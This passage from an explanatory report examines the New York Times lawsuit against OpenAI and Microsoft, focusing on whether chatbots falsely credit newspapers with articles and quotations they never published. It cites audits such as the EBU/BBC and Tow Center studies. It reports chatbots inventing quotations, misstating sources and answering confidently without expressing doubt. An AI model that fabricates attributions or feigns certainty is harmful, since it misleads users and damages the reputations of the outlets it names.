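In August Judge Stein refused to let either group add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's account of that ruling, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), mentions the voluntary dismissal of the dilution claims. The Times has since filed a third amended complaint, which OpenAI cites as docket entry 1677.

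That filing probably no longer pleads dilution, given the June draft and the August ruling. The available record does not confirm this, because it does not show the text of any dilution count in the version now in force. It is also unclear whether the dismissal was with prejudice. If it was not, the Times could in principle sue OpenAI and Microsoft over dilution again, subject to any time limits.

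All sides asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers fair use in training, fair use and implied permission in its browsing service, and the removal of copyright notices. It has no section on dilution. OpenAI mainly argues that nobody owns facts and that the models convey them in their own words. That argument would not excuse a false attribution, such as a headline the Times never ran, because it does not convey a fact the Times reported.

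It is less clear whether Microsoft's motion covers dilution. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, Microsoft asks the court to rule in its favour on everything that the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs allege against it in their current complaints. Read literally, that would include dilution if either complaint still contained it. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) describes only copyright arguments, which fits the view that dilution was no longer in the case by then. The publishers' own motion, as PPC Land summarises it, also concerns copying, copyright notices and damages.

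The court had not set a date for oral argument when the parties filed. Even if one side won these motions completely, the tarnishment question would probably remain unanswered in the Times's case. Ziff Davis could still raise it before Judge Stein through its claim over MASHABLE, if it has kept that claim. OpenAI's motion also covers the Ziff Davis suit, but it does not include a request for judgment on dilution.

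## How often chatbots misattribute news, and whether publishers are harmed

The newspapers dropped their dilution claims, so no judge or jury has decided how often chatbots credit a newspaper with things it never published, whether readers then think less of the newspaper, or whether the developers could have prevented these errors. Researchers have gathered evidence on each point, though usually for other purposes.

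### How often it happens

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. They gave each tool excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results. The AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Perplexity got 37% of its queries wrong, and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer.

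Most of those numbers do not measure what the Times alleged. The researchers gave the chatbots excerpts from real articles and asked where they came from, so a wrong answer could mean a bad link, the wrong article from the right newspaper, or the wrong newspaper. Grok 3, for instance, gave 154 links that led to error pages. The figure closest to false attribution is for DeepSeek, which credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Even those errors gave an outlet credit for someone else's real reporting, which would seldom embarrass it. The researchers also acknowledge that their test may not reflect typical use and that they ran each query only once.

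The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a study that came closer to the Times's complaint. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible, and its journalists rated the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant problems in 45% of the 2,709 answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20%.

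The broad "sourcing" category includes missing links and citations that do not support the text. The EBU also separately counted incorrect or unverifiable claims about the source. Most of these were phrases such as "according to RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster) with a link to another outlet or no link.

| Share of answers with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
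| Any significant problem | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% |
| A significant sourcing problem | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| An incorrect or unverifiable claim about the source | 4% at most | 4% at most | 4% at most | 54% |

The last row matters most here, and the two products in the Times's lawsuit, ChatGPT and Copilot, do fairly well in it. Some of the claims counted in that row may have been true, since an answer can credit a broadcaster correctly without including a link. Others were clearly false. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. When Canada's CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini replied that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change. None of Gemini's five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists could find the statements only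 in interviews with experts.

The 4% figure leaves out answers that link to a real report but misstate it, as Bing Chat did with the Times's article on heart-healthy eating. Among answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% contained significant inaccuracies that misrepresented its content. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. Perplexity, for example, invented two quotations about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham.

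Both percentages need some caution, because the broadcasters' own journalists did the marking and their employers have a stake in the results. The EBU also suspects that its instruction to use a particular broadcaster led Gemini to name that broadcaster whether or not it had a source. That instruction makes the study a reasonable model of someone asking what the Times reported, but a poor guide to ordinary use. The results also may not apply to the Times, which blocked ChatGPT's browsing software from its site in April 2024, because a chatbot that cannot open an article has to guess at more of its contents.

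Developers have since replaced the models in both tests. During the EBU study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The chatbots already seemed to be improving. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The true improvement may have been larger, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four chatbots in the first test and free versions in the second.

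The 2026 audits cover newer systems but mostly measure something other than misattribution. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on Canadian journalism. With web search on, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers about 140 articles but named a Canadian outlet in the text of only 28%. Bridgman and Owen object that newspapers get too little credit, which is the opposite of the Times's trademark complaint, since a chatbot cannot tarnish a newspaper it doesn't name. But when the researchers asked directly for sources, the models named outlets in 74% to 97% of answers, so false attribution is probably a risk mainly for people who ask for a newspaper by name.

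Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources do not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. This resembles the heart-healthy foods error, although an unsupported claim may still be true, and many of the sources are presumably not newspapers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that even assistants with web search are vulnerable to questions that contain a false premise, a weakness closer to the complaint's orange juice example.

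The best available estimate is that ChatGPT and Copilot made unsupported claims about their source in at most 4% of answers to questions about a named broadcaster in mid-2025. The rate would be considerably higher if it included misreported articles. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for the systems in the Times's 2023 complaint or for the ones people use now.

### What the chat logs can and cannot show

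The audits all rely on questions that researchers chose. The sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to produce for the lawsuit is much better evidence of what ordinary people ask. OpenAI reports that its expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The expert for the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs got almost the same rate, 0.00011%.

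This is strong evidence that regurgitation is rare, but it has no bearing on false attribution. The expert looked for text that matches existing articles, so the search would miss invented articles however often ChatGPT produced them. If the invented paragraph quoting Moira Forbes had appeared in the logs, the expert would have counted that conversation as free of copying.

The same expert also submitted prompts about 710 of the publishers' articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This finding does not show whether the outputs described the articles accurately, but the same outputs would be very useful for checking that.

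Someone could measure false attribution by searching the logs for the newspapers' names and checking each headline, quotation or recommendation against the newspapers' archives. This would be slow, since journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check a single answer, but a random sample of a few thousand mentions would be enough to estimate the rate. OpenAI's public brief reports no such count, and neither side has much reason to pay for one now that the newspapers have dropped their dilution claims.

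### Whether readers blame the newspaper

Readers seem to trust a chatbot more when it cites a newspaper they trust. In a study that CJR describes in another article, participants scanned citations for names such as the New York Times or CNN and used them to judge credibility quickly, often without clicking. Hagar, one of the researchers, recalled participants calling this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the chatbot.

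A survey of 1,000 people in the UK by the polling company Ipsos found the same pattern. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that trust in the answer exceeded 90% when people completely trusted the cited source. It fell to about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and to around 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey shows only a correlation, and it was part of a study by a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable.

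Both studies show a newspaper's name helping a chatbot, but a tarnishment claim depends on a chatbot's mistakes hurting the newspaper's reputation. The most direct evidence of this is BBC audience research, cited by the EBU, in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People also blamed the AI companies, but they expected a trusted outlet to protect how others represent its work. This somewhat weakens the objection that readers who know about hallucinations will blame only the chatbot.

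But these people were predicting how they would react to an error that someone had pointed out to them. In practice, readers first have to notice the error. Those who don't will keep trusting the newspaper, and those who look up the article will find that the chatbot made something up. The newspaper suffers most when readers learn that the advice was bad but still believe the newspaper gave it. This could easily happen to someone who bought an uncomfortable chair because a chatbot said Wirecutter recommended it.

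None of these studies showed people a false attribution and compared their opinion of the newspaper with that of a control group. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, and a judge would probably find it more persuasive than a survey about hypothetical errors.

### The Times's growth

OpenAI argues that the publishers have suffered no harm. It makes this argument against their copyright claims, but the same evidence would be useful against a dilution claim. OpenAI points out that the Times's revenue has risen substantially since ChatGPT's release, that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and that it is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. PPC Land reports that the Times's digital advertising revenue reached $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, 20.7% more than a year earlier.

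The Times reached record subscriptions three years after ChatGPT appeared, which makes it implausible that invented articles had badly damaged its name. Smaller damage is harder to rule out. The Times might have grown faster without the false attributions, and its accounts cannot show how many more people would have subscribed. Reputations also tend to change slowly. Worry about unreliable AI content could even have brought the Times enough new subscribers to mask a loss of trust among people who had seen a false attribution.

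Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by analysing data on individual users. He found that adopting ChatGPT made no difference to their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no analysis showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. His method handles the problem of general growth better than company accounts do. But it measures visits rather than opinions, and an average over all ChatGPT users could easily hide an effect on the few who saw a false attribution.

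Past losses also matter less because the statute requires only that dilution be likely. A publisher would argue that its reputation can suffer before the damage appears in its accounts. A judge could fairly reply that if harm were likely, there should be some evidence of it after more than three years of heavy chatbot use.

### A hypothetical estimate

The likely harm depends on how many queries name the newspaper, how often the answers falsely credit it, and what share of users believe those answers. Multiplying these gives the number of people deceived. The table below assumes one billion queries a month. All its numbers are hypothetical, but the rates of 4% and 15% are similar to the EBU's findings, and 35% is close to the share of UK adults who told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

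| Hypothetical case | Queries naming the Times | False-attribution rate | Users who believe the answer | People deceived each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 200 |
| Middle | 1 in 2,000 | 4% | 35% | 7,000 |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 60% | 90,000 |

In the middle case, 500,000 queries name the Times, 20,000 of the answers falsely credit it, and 7,000 users believe them. The high result is 450 times the low one, although none of the assumptions looks absurd. At the middle rate, a sample of 20 million queries would contain about 400 false attributions, and a search for copied text would find none of them.

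An invented article can deceive readers without damaging the Times, because many sound respectable. If only one in 20 of the answers readers believed made the newspaper look bad, the middle case would fall to 350 people a month, which is tiny beside 12 million subscribers. But the damage would accumulate, and a single dangerous answer, such as the one in which ChatGPT said the Chicago Tribune had recommended a recalled infant lounger, could do more harm than thousands of dull ones.

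### Whether the developers could have prevented it

To win money for tarnishment, a publisher has to prove that the defendant intended to harm its reputation. Proof that the errors were avoidable would help but would not be enough. It would help because a company that ignores an easy fix looks worse than one with an unsolved technical problem.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, who partly blame hallucination on tests that reward guessing, proposed in September 2025 that tests stop penalising uncertainty. Suppose a test gave one point for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer and gave none for "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right would lose 0.8 points on average, and a model would do better to say "I don't know" unless it was more than 50% sure.

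A publisher could use this argument to show that OpenAI's own researchers had identified a cause that developers could control. OpenAI could reply that the paper appeared almost two years after the Times sued, and that an incentive to guess affects every subject equally. It could add that tuning models for high test scores is not an attempt to injure the Times.

Models can learn to refuse when they are unsure, though many users would find that frustrating. Bridgman and Owen also asked models about Canadian news with web search switched off, including stories from after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT and Grok often invented confident accounts of events they could not have known about, while the cheaper of the two Claude models tended to refuse when unsure. On stories from before its training data ended, that Claude model showed at least some knowledge in only 32% of its answers,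 compared with 89% to 94% for the cheaper models from the other three companies. Bridgman and Owen attribute the gap to its caution, not to missing training data.

Chatbots had been refusing fewer questions. The EBU counted refusals in only 0.5% of answers, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier study. It also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to web search and thought it had increased the amount of false information in answers about the news.

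A chatbot could avoid both guessing and refusing by answering the question but leaving out a newspaper's name unless it had retrieved a page from that newspaper. This rule would have caught Gemini's answer about the Los Angeles fires, but it would also remove some correct attributions that a model had learned in training. The EBU's results suggest that design matters a great deal, since three chatbots each made unsupported claims about their sources in at most 4% of answers, while Gemini did so in 54%.

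Misreporting a real article looks harder to prevent. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, so no developer had found a solution the others lacked. One of OpenAI's safeguards against copying may make misreporting more common. It limits how many words from any one source can appear in a Browse answer, which forces the model to paraphrase, and each paraphrase could change the meaning.

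A publisher arguing wilfulness would therefore have a stronger case with invented articles than with misreported ones. A jury might find a developer reckless if it knew of the complaints and still let its chatbot credit the Times with articles the chatbot had never retrieved, but the statute requires intent, not just recklessness.
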